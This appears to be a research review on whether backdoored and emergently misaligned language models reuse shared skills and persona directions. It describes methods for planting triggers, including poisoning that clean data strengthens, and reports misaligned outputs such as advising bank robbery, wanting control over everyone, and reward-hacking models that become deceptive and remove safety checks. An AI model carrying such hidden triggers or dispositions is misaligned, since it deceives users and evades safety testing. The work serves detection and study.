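# Do triggered harmful behaviors in language models reuse general skills and shared persona directions?

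## The parts of a triggered behavior and what it means to reuse them

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior that someone has put into the model through its training data or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. Similar behavior can arise unintentionally when training data contains bad examples that share a recognizable feature. Both are called conditional behaviors because the model shows them only when its input has a certain property. Harmful conditional behaviors worry safety testers because a test without the cue won't reveal them.

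A model with a triggered behavior has to detect the trigger and then produce the behavior. It is an open question whether the second step needs its own mechanisms inside the network or whether the model combines skills and inclinations it already had. The answer matters for detection because an inspector could in principle find mechanisms that exist only for the harmful behavior, whereas shared mechanisms are also present in harmless models.

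### One small backdoored model

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives an example small enough to analyze in parts. Khilar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a very small open model, to answer questions about capital cities. (Fine-tuning means training a model further on a small specialized dataset.) Many of the questions included a suggested answer, such as "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito." The model learned to answer Lima regardless. But an eighth of the training examples began with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and in those the model learned to agree with whatever the user suggested. Other examples paired near-copies of the phrase, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", with honest answers, so that an unusual prefix alone did not predict agreement.

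For a working backdoor of this kind, the attack success rate (the share of triggered prompts on which the model follows the wrong suggestion) is near 1.00. Accuracy on questions without the phrase stays at about 0.88, the same as before the backdoor was added, so an owner who never types "Quartz ledger:" has no reason to suspect a backdoor.

The phrase is the *trigger*. The *payload* is the agreement with a wrong answer and the computation that produces it. There must also be a *link*, which is whatever inside the network connects recognition of the trigger to the payload. Khilar has some evidence, from seventeen related models with other trigger phrases, that these parts of a backdoor can be separated. One edit stopped the early layers from responding to a single token (a word or piece of a word) that a scan of the weights had identified as probably part of the trigger. Average attack success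 fell from 1.00 to 0.14, and ordinary accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.82. Another edit did not target the trigger and instead subtracted a generic sycophancy vector (sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear). Attack success fell to 0.03, but accuracy fell to 0.67.

Intervening on either the trigger or the payload can therefore disrupt the behavior, and a vector containing nothing about the trigger phrase was enough to affect the payload. Neither intervention is precise, though. Even blocking a random token instead of a trigger token lowered attack success to 0.65, and accuracy fell by twenty points after the sycophancy edit, which suggests that the edit damaged a good deal besides the backdoor.

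### Skill and disposition

The payload itself has two parts, a *skill* and a *disposition*. When the model agrees that the capital is Quito, the skill is finding the suggested city in the question and repeating it, which the honest version of the model can surely do as well. The disposition is the inclination to agree with the user even when the model has the information to answer correctly. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, calling what a system can do its capabilities and what it "tends" to do its propensities.

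More of a capability never makes a task harder, but a model does well only when its propensity falls within a certain range. A financial adviser, for example, can be too cautious or too reckless. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) models this mathematically, with the usual capability curve as a special case.

We should expect a triggered behavior to reuse the model's existing skills. If a backdoor makes a model write malware, it is very unlikely that a few thousand training examples built a second programming ability alongside the one the model already had. The contested question is whether a disposition to act badly also existed in the model before the backdoor was trained, so that the trigger only has to switch it on.

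### The tools

Answering that requires methods from mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behavior.

Nearly all current language models pass each token through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. After a few layers, the list for a word such as "ledger" also holds information about the preceding words. The numbers that a particular input produces are the model's *activations*. A *direction* is a fixed vector in the same space, and how far an activation extends along it often tracks some property, such as whether the text is in French.

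*Steering* means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see the effect. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) found a refusal direction by attaching openings like "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me" to the same instructions and comparing the activations. Adding that direction makes a chat model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. *Ablation* removes the part of the activations that lies along a direction. If the model then stops refusing, refusal depended on that direction. Roughly, steering tests whether a direction is sufficient for a behavior and ablation tests whether it is necessary, though *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the results hold only for the distribution of inputs tested.

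A *probe* is a simple, usually linear, classifier that reads a property off the activations, such as whether the user's suggestion is wrong. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) mentions earlier work in which sycophancy was easy to read from the activations, but steering succeeded only through a small number of attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). The paper itself reports no usable linear direction for capitulation in the two small models it tested, which is a reason not to assume that every disposition corresponds to a simple vector.

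*Low-rank fine-tuning*, or LoRA, freezes the model's original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small correction, so that the new matrix is $W_0 + sBA$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices and $s$ is a scaling constant. At rank 1, the smallest case, $A$ is a vector that turns the input into a single number, and the adapter adds the vector $B$ to the layer's output in proportion to that number. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) added rank-1 corrections throughout a 32-billion-parameter model, training fewer than 0.03% as many parameters as the model contains. Accuracy on problems from a mathematics competition rose from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% for full fine-tuning. An adapter this small has little room to store a new reasoning skill, so it probably draws on one the model already has.

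A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is an *SAE latent*. In an SAE for their adapter, Ward and colleagues found a latent that is active on the word "is" when it expresses equality in a mathematical definition.

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another. One could run the Peru question with and without "Quartz ledger:", copy the eighth layer's activation from the triggered run into the plain one, and see whether the answer changes to Quito. If so, that activation carries the information needed to produce the payload. Repeating this for each layer shows where in the network that information is. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) does this for positive and negative sentiment.

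### Emergent misalignment

The best-known hint that bad dispositions might be shared comes from models fine-tuned without a deliberate trigger. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without being asked for it or warning them. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Its frequency also depends heavily on the questions asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives Betley and colleagues' figures as 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues,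 2026) narrows the definition to cases where the prompt and the bad content both lie outside the training domain and the change is not merely a loss of capability. Under this definition, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice does not count if it answers "How do I make a quick buck?" with more risky advice. Sometimes the misbehavior appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training data, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) call *conditional misalignment* in their paper of that name. Researchers still dispute why narrow data has such broad effects. One account points to persona directions, which are associated with acting as a certain kind of character.

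### The simplest model of reuse

Suppose that a trigger works by pushing the residual stream along a direction the model already uses for something else. Write $h$ for the activation the model would have had without the backdoor, $x$ for the input, and

$$h' = h + g(x)\,v.$$

Here $v$ is the existing direction, and $g(x)$ is a number near 0 when the trigger is absent and near 1 when it is present. In this picture, $g$ is the link, $v$ starts the payload, and fine-tuning only had to build $g$.

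In a toy example with invented numbers, the residual stream has three entries. The first measures how strongly the model's knowledge favors Lima, and the second measures how inclined the model is to defer to the user. The third is unused and stays at 0 in a clean model. The model answers Lima if the first entry exceeds the sum of the other two, and Quito otherwise. On the Peru question, the clean model has $h = (3, 1, 0)$ and answers Lima.

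Suppose a fine-tune adds $gv$ to the activation, where $v = (0, 4, 0)$ is pure deference and $g$ is $0.02$ on ordinary prompts and $0.97$ after "Quartz ledger:". Without the trigger, the activation is $(3, 1.08, 0)$ and the model still answers Lima. With the trigger, the activation is $(3, 4.88, 0)$ and the model answers Quito. The first entry is $3$ in both cases, so the model has lost none of its knowledge of geography.

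A different fine-tune might write to the idle entry, with $v = (0, 0, 4)$. The trigger then gives $(3, 1, 3.88)$, the last two entries again add up to 4.88, and the answer is again Quito. The two backdoors produce the same answers and have the same attack success rate. We can tell them apart by ablating entries in a clean model with a pushy user, where $h = (3, 3.5, 0)$ and the model gives in and answers Quito without a backdoor. Ablating the second entry changes the answer back to Lima, while ablating the third has no effect because no clean model uses it.

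Real systems come fairly close to the formula. Lee and colleagues built one by hand, with a switch that compares the activation with a "condition vector" and adds the refusal direction only if the match exceeds a threshold. With this switch and no change to its weights, a small chat model refused to write a story romanticizing suicide but still answered a question about which countries use the euro. This shows that a new link to an old behavior can work, but leaves open whether training would produce the same solution.

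Rank-1 LoRA backdoors have this form almost by construction, because the vector that reads the input supplies $g$ and the vector that writes supplies $v$. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained 48 of these backdoors with short lists of related words as payloads. For example, a mention of Norway led to "rage, hate, destroy". Backdoors triggered by a three-digit code fired on 95.3% of held-out trigger prompts and 0.1% of other codes. Those triggered by a thematic word fired on 97.7% of held-out trigger prompts and 2.0% of control sentences. So $g$ can be a sharp switch, although codes chosen to resemble the correct one still set off the backdoor 4.5% of the time.

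However, there need not be a separate component that computes $g$ and then releases $v$. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that many LoRA fine-tunes of the model Gemma 3 12B amount to adding one nearly constant vector. They then trained a single vector to produce a backdoor for risky choices and added it on *every* prompt, with or without the trigger. The model's behavior still depended on the trigger, with accuracy near 1.0 on held-out prompts of the kind used in training. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that when the trigger is in the prompt, attention picks up information there that points towards risk. When they patched the base model's attention queries (the vectors that determine where a token attends) back into the steered model, the backdoor stopped working.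 The formula therefore describes the net effect on the activations, and the link between trigger and behavior may be spread over mechanisms the model already had before fine-tuning.

### Three hypotheses

The toy example had a shared backdoor and a dedicated one. Real cases may also combine the two, so there are three hypotheses to test. The predictions below are for the simplest form of each hypothesis.

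| | Everything dedicated | New link, shared payload | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does $v$ occur in clean models? | No, fine-tuning creates it | Yes, and ordinary prompts already move activations along it | Some of the payload's directions do |
| Does removing $v$ from other models change their behavior? | No | Yes, for example by making them less deferential | Yes for the shared part, but removing that part may not stop the backdoor |
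| Does a narrow payload spread? | No, the trigger brings out only the trained act | Yes, if the shared part is a disposition | Partly |
| What can be seen without the trigger? | New weights for both link and payload, idle in the activations | New weights for the link only | The link and the dedicated part of the payload |

The top row is harder to check than it looks. Clean models contain candidates for a sycophancy direction. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), steering moved the sycophancy rate of an ordinary Gemma chat model between 63% and 82%. In a Llama model, though, the vectors for agreeing with false facts and for agreeing with opinions were much less interchangeable, so there may be several sycophancy directions, and a backdoor might use any of them. Khilar's experiments do not compare the backdoored models' payload with a direction of this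 kind.

Geometry doesn't settle the matter either. When Wang and colleagues retrained a vector for the same task from different random starting points, the results pointed in quite different directions. A payload vector that looks unlike every known direction may therefore still work through shared mechanisms, which is why interventions on other models (the second row) are better evidence than resemblance. Results from the rank-1 backdoors are more favorable to reuse. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a text generator to write passages that excite a given direction in the *unmodified* model. When given the write vector of a backdoor with a thematic trigger, the generator produced one of the payload's words in 85% of samples, so ordinary text can excite roughly the same direction. With numeric triggers, the figure was only 21%. A list of words about rage is also an easy case, since any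 language model must represent rage somehow.

Spread, in the third row, is predicted when a trigger reuses a disposition but not when it reuses a skill. If "Quartz ledger:" turns on deference in general, for example, the phrase should also make the model accept bad arithmetic. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models in which trigger words make an English text continue in another language, and found that the trigger relies on many of the same attention heads as natural text in that language. That fits a new link to a shared payload, but the ability to write French has no associated misbehavior that could spread. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied the same type of trigger and reports a result closer to the mixed hypothesis. The signal travels through the middle layers at right angles to the model's normal direction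 for French, and only the last layer processes the two in the same way.

The bottom row matters to an inspector who does not know the trigger. As long as $g(x)$ is near 0 on ordinary prompts, $h'$ is almost equal to $h$, and the activations look nearly the same under all three hypotheses. The hypotheses differ in how much there is to find in the weights. If the payload is shared, every clean model also contains $v$, so finding it in a suspect model is not evidence of a backdoor, and the search narrows to the link. Finding the link may still not show the inspector what behavior it leads to. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which used SAEs to examine language-switching backdoors, reports a consistent split between detecting a trigger and controlling the behavior that follows.

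## Theoretical arguments for shared and for dedicated machinery

Fine-tuning starts from a network that already has many capabilities, and the gradients shrink once the training loss is low. Small weight changes that lower the loss therefore have an advantage over large ones. In theory, this favors reuse, because strengthening a direction that the rest of the network already responds to takes a smaller change than building a new computation and connecting it to the output.

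### The efficiency argument

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine-tuning has to raise some output by 1. One unit of weight change along an existing direction raises the output by 10, because later layers already act on that direction. One unit along an unused direction raises it by only 1. If the penalty on a change is its squared size, using only the existing direction incurs a penalty of $0.1^2 = 0.01$, and using only the unused one incurs a penalty of 1. The solution with the lowest penalty uses both, and their contributions to the output are proportional to the squared sensitivities, 100 to 1, so the existing direction supplies about 99% of the effect. Plain gradient descent starting from zero gives the same split, because it moves each weight in proportion to the output's sensitivity to it.

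Even in this favorable case, we should expect a mostly shared payload with a small dedicated remainder. The factor of 10 is also an assumption. If no existing direction changes the output much, reuse has no advantage.

Wang and colleagues found nearly constant vectors in their fine-tunes, which is fairly direct evidence that training often works this way. Their adapters had room for 64 independent directions, yet the vectors they added almost always lay along a single line, even on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. For a model that had learned to make safe choices, the tokens nearest to that line included "cautious", "lowering" and the Chinese for "reduce". Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents the concept and uses it in its circuits, so a push towards the concept helps with the training task and also changes related behavior. The vectors for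 their other tasks had no such readable neighbors, so the evidence for a pre-existing concept is weaker there.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports a similar result for a skill, backtracking, in which a reasoning model writes a word such as "Wait" and reconsiders. A vector computed from the model's activations before reasoning training makes the fine-tuned model backtrack more. The vector does not simply raise the probability of words like "Wait", so it probably represents something more abstract that fine-tuning repurposed.

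In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for runs that reach the same loss without broad misalignment. They found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Such runs would be expected if broad misalignment were a quirk of one training recipe. The schedule is only one part of a recipe, but the result fits an argument by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that broad misalignment is easier to induce than the task-specific kind.

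### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Efficiency explains why training would strengthen an existing direction, but not why a direction that helps a model write insecure code should also make it praise Nazis.

One of the two explanations Nadaf contrasts is the *inference* account, in which training examples are evidence about their author. Suppose the odds that the author is malicious start at 1 to 999, and a malicious author is three times as likely as a conscientious one to write each piece of insecure code. After ten examples, the odds are $3^{10}/999$, or about 59 to 1. In a security course, either author would be about equally likely to write the same code, so the odds barely move. If the model uses one estimate of the author for every topic, revising that estimate changes its answers on every topic.

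In the *accumulation* account, gradients change whichever directions help with the narrow task, and some of those directions also affect unrelated behavior. The broad change in behavior is a by-product and does not depend on the model estimating what the author is like.

Minegishi and colleagues (2026) have a geometric explanation. A network represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so it stores them in *superposition*, as directions that are not quite at right angles. Let $d_i$ be the unit vector of the feature that the training data rewards and $d_j$ the unit vector of a harmful feature. In the simplest version of the derivation, a gradient step moves the activation by $\eta d_i$, and the activation along the harmful feature then changes by

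$$d_j^\top(\eta\, d_i) = \eta\cos\theta_{ij},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two. With a cosine of 0.3, a push of 2 along the trained feature adds 0.6 to the harmful one, though no training example rewarded it. Minegishi and colleagues tested the idea with SAEs and found that features from misalignment-inducing data lie closer to features of harmful behavior than features from other data do.

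This account is close to accumulation, but it also specifies *which* unrelated behaviors should change. It is hard to separate from inference. If the features for insecure code and for malice lie close together because the same people tend to produce both, the overlap may be how the network stores the inference.

The inference and accumulation accounts make different predictions. If inference is right, the link between bad code and bad character exists before fine-tuning starts, and holding the relevant subspace fixed should stop the spread. Dividing a fixed number of bad examples among several domains should also make the spread worse, since an author who is careless about medicine, money and code is probably careless in general. If the spread is only a by-product of accumulated gradient updates, it could still happen through other subspaces when one is held fixed, and dividing the examples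 should weaken it.

Nadaf tested for a coupling at the first optimizer step by measuring how far training on insecure code, with or without an educational framing, would shift a 14-billion-parameter model's preference towards misaligned answers on unrelated prompts. The shift was larger without the framing in 69% of 75 prompt clusters. This supports the view that the model infers intent, because the code was identical and only the apparent intent differed. However, the difference was about 7% of the shift common to both datasets, and a step on harmless chat pointed more directly towards misaligned answers than either insecure-code step did. After 375 steps, the models trained with the educational framing gave misaligned answers somewhat more often than those trained without it (4.5 to 8.0%, against 1.8 to 5.2%). Apparent intent therefore has a detectable effect on the gradient, but it accounts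 for a small part of the shift in this model.

Another of Nadaf's measurements goes against the strongest version of the inference argument, which predicts that the model can move along the persona direction with almost no increase in its original loss. The loss curves upward about seven times as steeply along the persona directions as along random ones. This is less of a problem for the efficiency argument. Steep curvature means that a small weight change has a large effect, which is why the existing direction needed only a small change in the toy example. The change harms the model's old behavior, but a narrow dataset contains few examples where this harm would raise the loss.

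Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) are more skeptical in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the center of the training data in the original model's activations, then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, prompts nearer the center drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The original models showed almost no such trend. Using the best layer and averaging prompts in bins of up to 20 made the correlation look stronger, but the pattern held in all twelve settings. A model that is only prompted to adopt an evil persona shows no such trend, and Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does something other than switch on a persona.

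They also found that the same bad content caused about half as much misalignment, on average, when it was written as code instead of as advice. In one model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it *more* misaligned. These results are hard to reconcile with a single evil direction that all bad data strengthens. They are compatible with overlap between features, and with a version of inference in which the model learns about the people who write one kind of text. Domingues and colleagues regard the question as open, partly because training setups differ too much to test the explanations against each other.

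### How clean data can teach a trigger

Efficiency also affects whether training links the behavior to the trigger. If every bad example contains both a familiar task and a trigger, training can attach the behavior to either one, and the task is usually the stronger feature. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) models this as a regression in which adding clean examples can create a backdoor that the poisoned examples could not create by themselves.

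Ridge regression fits a line while penalizing large coefficients. Give each poisoned example a task feature of 10, a trigger feature of 1 and a trait score of 1. Clean examples have the same task feature, no trigger and a trait score of 0. Let $b_1$ be the part of the trait that the fitted model credits to the task and $b_2$ the part that it credits to the trigger. With 400 poisoned examples, $n_c$ clean ones and a penalty of 100 on the squared coefficients, training minimizes

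$$400\,(1-b_1-b_2)^2 + n_c\,b_1^2 + b_1^2 + 100\,b_2^2.$$

The last two terms are the penalty. The penalty for attributing the trait to the task is a hundredth of the penalty for attributing it to the trigger, because the task feature is ten times as large. But each clean example adds 1 to the loss for attributing the trait to the task, since it shows the task without the trait.

| Clean examples | Credit to task ($b_1$) | Credit to trigger ($b_2$) |
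|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

An ordinary chat question with the trigger contains no trace of the training task, so only $b_2$ affects the answer. A tester who trained on the 400 poisoned examples alone would see almost nothing. In general, with $n_p$ poisoned examples, the trigger's share of the trait is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

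Here $a$ and $c$ are the penalties for crediting the task and the trigger (1 and 100 in the example), and $q$ is the similarity of the clean examples to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. Unrelated clean data ($q=0$) has no effect. With only 40 poisoned examples, the share cannot exceed 0.29, however much clean data is added.

Clarke and colleagues tested the idea by telling a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and having it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept only plain lists of numbers, so the data contained no German. A second copy, the student, trained on 5,000 of these lists and never answered in German. After training on the same lists plus 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered 72.0% of Michael's questions in German and never answered other users in German. Training for the same number of steps on Michael's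 lists alone produced no German, so longer training does not explain the result. Removing the names from all the data eliminated the effect in all nine settings they tried.

In *subliminal learning*, a model (the teacher) passes a trait to a copy of itself (the student) through data unrelated to the trait. For example, a teacher can pass on a tendency to speak German through lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that when the teacher is steered, the student learns the teacher's steering vector, even when the trait does not show in the student's answers.

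Clarke and colleagues measured how an instruction to answer in German shifts the original model's activations at layer 34, and looked for the same shift in the students. In the original model, the shift is a vector of length 736. The activations of the student trained on mixed data had moved 600 units in that direction on Michael's questions, but almost at right angles to it on other users' questions. A student trained only on poisoned lists had moved 100 units for Michael and 51 for others, too little to affect its answers. This backdoor's payload is therefore largely the model's ordinary shift into German, and the clean data linked the trigger to it. In students with five triggers for five languages, though, the main directions of the weight update were no closer to the language directions than expected by chance, so an inspector comparing weights with known directions could have missed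 the reuse.

An experiment with an image classifier shows more clearly which features a network learns to associate with a poisoned label. The poisoned examples were digits from 0 to 4 with a white corner patch and the label 7, and the training data also included correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. With 500 poisoned digits and no clean ones from 0 to 4, the network classified 83.5% of *unpatched* digits from 0 to 4 as 7s, because it had associated the label with the digits themselves. It classified only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%.

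The experiment with a harmful payload used *inoculation prompting*, a safety technique that adds an explicit request for bad behavior to the bad training examples, in the hope that the model won't misbehave without the request. The poisoned examples were answers that game a grading criterion, under a system prompt telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were Qwen's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt. When the model was trained on poisoned examples alone, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When Clarke and colleagues replaced four fifths of the 970 examples with clean ones, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the assistant prompt stayed at 4.5%.

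One of the new answers called chemotherapy a scam, which is nothing like the low-stakes tasks in the training data. That points to a disposition the model already had, or at least to a very general one. Replacing the clean answers with general instructions gave a rate of 9.7%, and replacing them with mathematics problems gave 6.0%, roughly in line with the model's $q$. These figures are the highest rate in each run, averaged over three runs, so the contrast is more informative than the exact levels. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026), a shorter account of the work, limits the claim to small models and datasets constructed for the work.

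The regression model predicts that poisoned examples alone never teach the trigger, but 50,000 of them taught it to the model Gemma-3-4b-it. The regression model also has no optimizer, so it cannot explain why Gemma never learned the German backdoor when trained with plain gradient descent instead of the adaptive method AdamW. The effect does not occur with every dataset. Risky financial advice made Qwen broadly misaligned without clean data, and the main effect of adding clean data was to confine the misbehavior to prompts containing the trigger.

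### When a payload needs parts of its own

The efficiency argument for shared machinery is weakest when the payload is arbitrary. Suppose a trigger makes a model print one particular string of twenty random lowercase letters. The model can already print letters, but the choice of string contains about 94 bits of information ($20\log_2 26$) that no existing feature holds. Training has to store those bits, and whatever stores them is used only by the backdoor. Printing the string also involves no disposition that could spread.

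Many payloads fall between this and general malice. A backdoor that inserts one specific flaw into one company's login code needs ordinary programming skill and perhaps some willingness to do harm, but also stored information about the flaw and the company. Wang and colleagues' risk backdoor may be a mild example of narrow learning. The backdoor worked, but the models were worse than the original at reporting that they had one. This is only suggestive, because a model could reuse a general inclination to take risks without being able to report it.

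Training can also discourage reuse. In the first toy example, producing the effect carried a penalty of 0.01 through the existing direction and 1 through the unused one. If we add a further penalty $\mu$ for the existing direction's side effects on other behavior, the unused direction produces more than half of the effect once $\mu$ exceeds 0.99. But if the added penalty applies only to bad behavior on prompts *without* the trigger, as it does with clean data, a sharper link between trigger and payload is enough to avoid it, and the payload can stay shared. To force a narrow payload, the training data would need to include triggered prompts on other subjects with good answers.

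An attacker doesn't have to rely on ordinary training to create a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient algorithm can find.

These arguments depend on sensitivities that theory doesn't supply. The sensitivities evidently favor reuse when the payload is speaking German. If the payload is harmful, someone has to find the candidate direction before fine-tuning, as Nadaf has tried to do in a frozen model, and then check whether training works through it. A trigger trained to produce one harmful act also needs testing on subjects outside its training data, to see whether the misbehavior spreads.

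## Experiments that found misaligned-persona directions after fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for a candidate direction before any fine-tuning. In the experiments that made persona directions well known, researchers first fine-tuned a model until it misbehaved, then looked for what had changed inside it. None of these models has a trigger. They misbehave on ordinary questions, so in the formula $h' = h + g(x)\,v$ the factor $g$ is well above 0 on many prompts. We can therefore learn about the payload $v$ from these experiments, but not about how a cue might switch it on.

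### Comparing GPT-4o before and after bad advice

The best-known of these experiments comes from OpenAI. It appeared in June 2025 and then at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended Betley and colleagues' finding from insecure code to bad advice. (They are a different group from the Wang, Engels and colleagues who found nearly constant vectors in Gemma fine-tunes.)

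The OpenAI team used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and to give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers from any field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting cash. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini, even though a reward is a single number and gives the model no bad text to imitate. The team took this as a hint that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

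To find what had changed, they trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model (the model before its training as a chat assistant) as it processed pretraining documents. The autoencoder has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active on any one token.

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misbehavior, and averaged each latent's activation over the tokens. They kept the 1,000 latents whose activation rose most, on average, across nine misaligned models.
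2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misbehavior.
3. For each of the 40 they tried a range of strengths and chose the highest one that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effect.
4. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction along each of the ten, and misbehavior fell.

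This procedure is biased towards finding reuse. A dictionary learned from pretraining text can describe a fine-tuned model only in terms of features that were useful for representing that text. If fine-tuning had also created new features, the dictionary would not include them.

Each latent's number is its rank in the first step. The latent with the strongest effect on behavior is #10, and others among the final ten rank as low as #573, so the latents that change most are not the ones that affect behavior most. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same when they repeated the method on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Most of the 200 latents that rose or fell furthest concerned things like prompt structure, and the size of a latent's rise did not predict its effect.

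Vetter and colleagues' replication also addresses the worry that, among a thousand latents used for steering, some will produce nasty text by chance. They picked about 30 features per model by their descriptions (jailbreaks, manipulation, mockery and so on). A fifth of these caused misalignment, while features drawn at random from the same pool almost never did. In three of the models, the chosen features produced coherent misaligned answers 2.2 to 4.6% of the time on average at their best steering strength, compared with 0.06 to 0.20% for the random ones. Some features had much stronger effects. One in Gemma 3 27B, which is active on attempts to talk the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode, made 62% of answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning that model reached at most 35%.

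### What the latents respond to

Wang and colleagues call latent #10 the "toxic persona". On web text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as two wartime airmen laughing about the mansions they had fired into. On chat data, it is most active on jailbreaks, especially those that ask the model to play a character without limits. A randomly chosen jailbreak of that kind activates it more strongly than a randomly chosen jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. Steering the original GPT-4o along #10 produces a comically evil character. When offered a single wish, the steered model responded with a request for unlimited control over everyone's lives.

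Six of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm or something close to it. Latent #89 activates on long passages of mock advice, such as a parody of a yoga class that tells the reader to land on the neck. Latent #31 activates on reports of people speaking sarcastically, and #55 on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. The other three in this group cover "what not to do" lists, understatement and scathing reviews. The last three latents are broader, two for fiction and one for first-person prose.

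These latents cause different kinds of misbehavior. Steering with #10 makes the model recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, while steering with #31 does produce factual errors. Training on obviously wrong advice raises the sarcasm latents and leads to more absurd answers, while training on subtly wrong advice raises the understatement latent instead. Models fine-tuned on insecure code talk more about control and violating privacy, and those fine-tuned on bad advice are more likely to give users harmful advice. No single latent reproduced any fine-tuned model's mix of misbehavior. Domingues and colleagues compared 8 models and 13 datasets and also found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways.

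Wang and colleagues also steered the original GPT-4o along #10, changing nothing else, and measured its loss on each training set. The loss fell on all the wrong-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct ones. So even before fine-tuning changed any weights, the model had a direction that made bad advice more probable, as the efficiency argument requires. The test does not measure how much of fine-tuning's effect came through that direction.

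### The early rise and the quick repair

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers in varying proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misbehavior appeared on their tests once 25% of the health answers, or 75% of the code answers, were incorrect. Latent #10 had already risen substantially when only 5% were incorrect, while the behavioral score was still 0%.

A GPT-4o fine-tuned on programs that cheat their unit tests showed something similar. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet #10 was more active in it than in a version trained on programs that don't cheat. On other tests, the model trained on cheating programs was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks.

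This is the best evidence so far that a shared payload can be detected before it shows in behavior. We should expect this from any behavior with a threshold. In the toy example about Peru, a small push raised deference from 1 to 1.08 and the answer stayed Lima. Detecting the payload early requires the original model for comparison and prompts on which the feature is active. A developer can easily meet the first requirement. The second is easier to meet than it sounds, at least here. When the OpenAI team compared activations on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 test prompts, latent #10 and the three main sarcasm latents still ranked between 45th and 73rd out of 2.1 million. This could be quite different with a trigger, because the feature might be active only on triggered text.

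Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment just as quickly by fine-tuning the model trained on insecure code on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. (They report a total of 120 examples, but 35 times four is 140.) Misalignment fell to 0.1%, which was one ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%.

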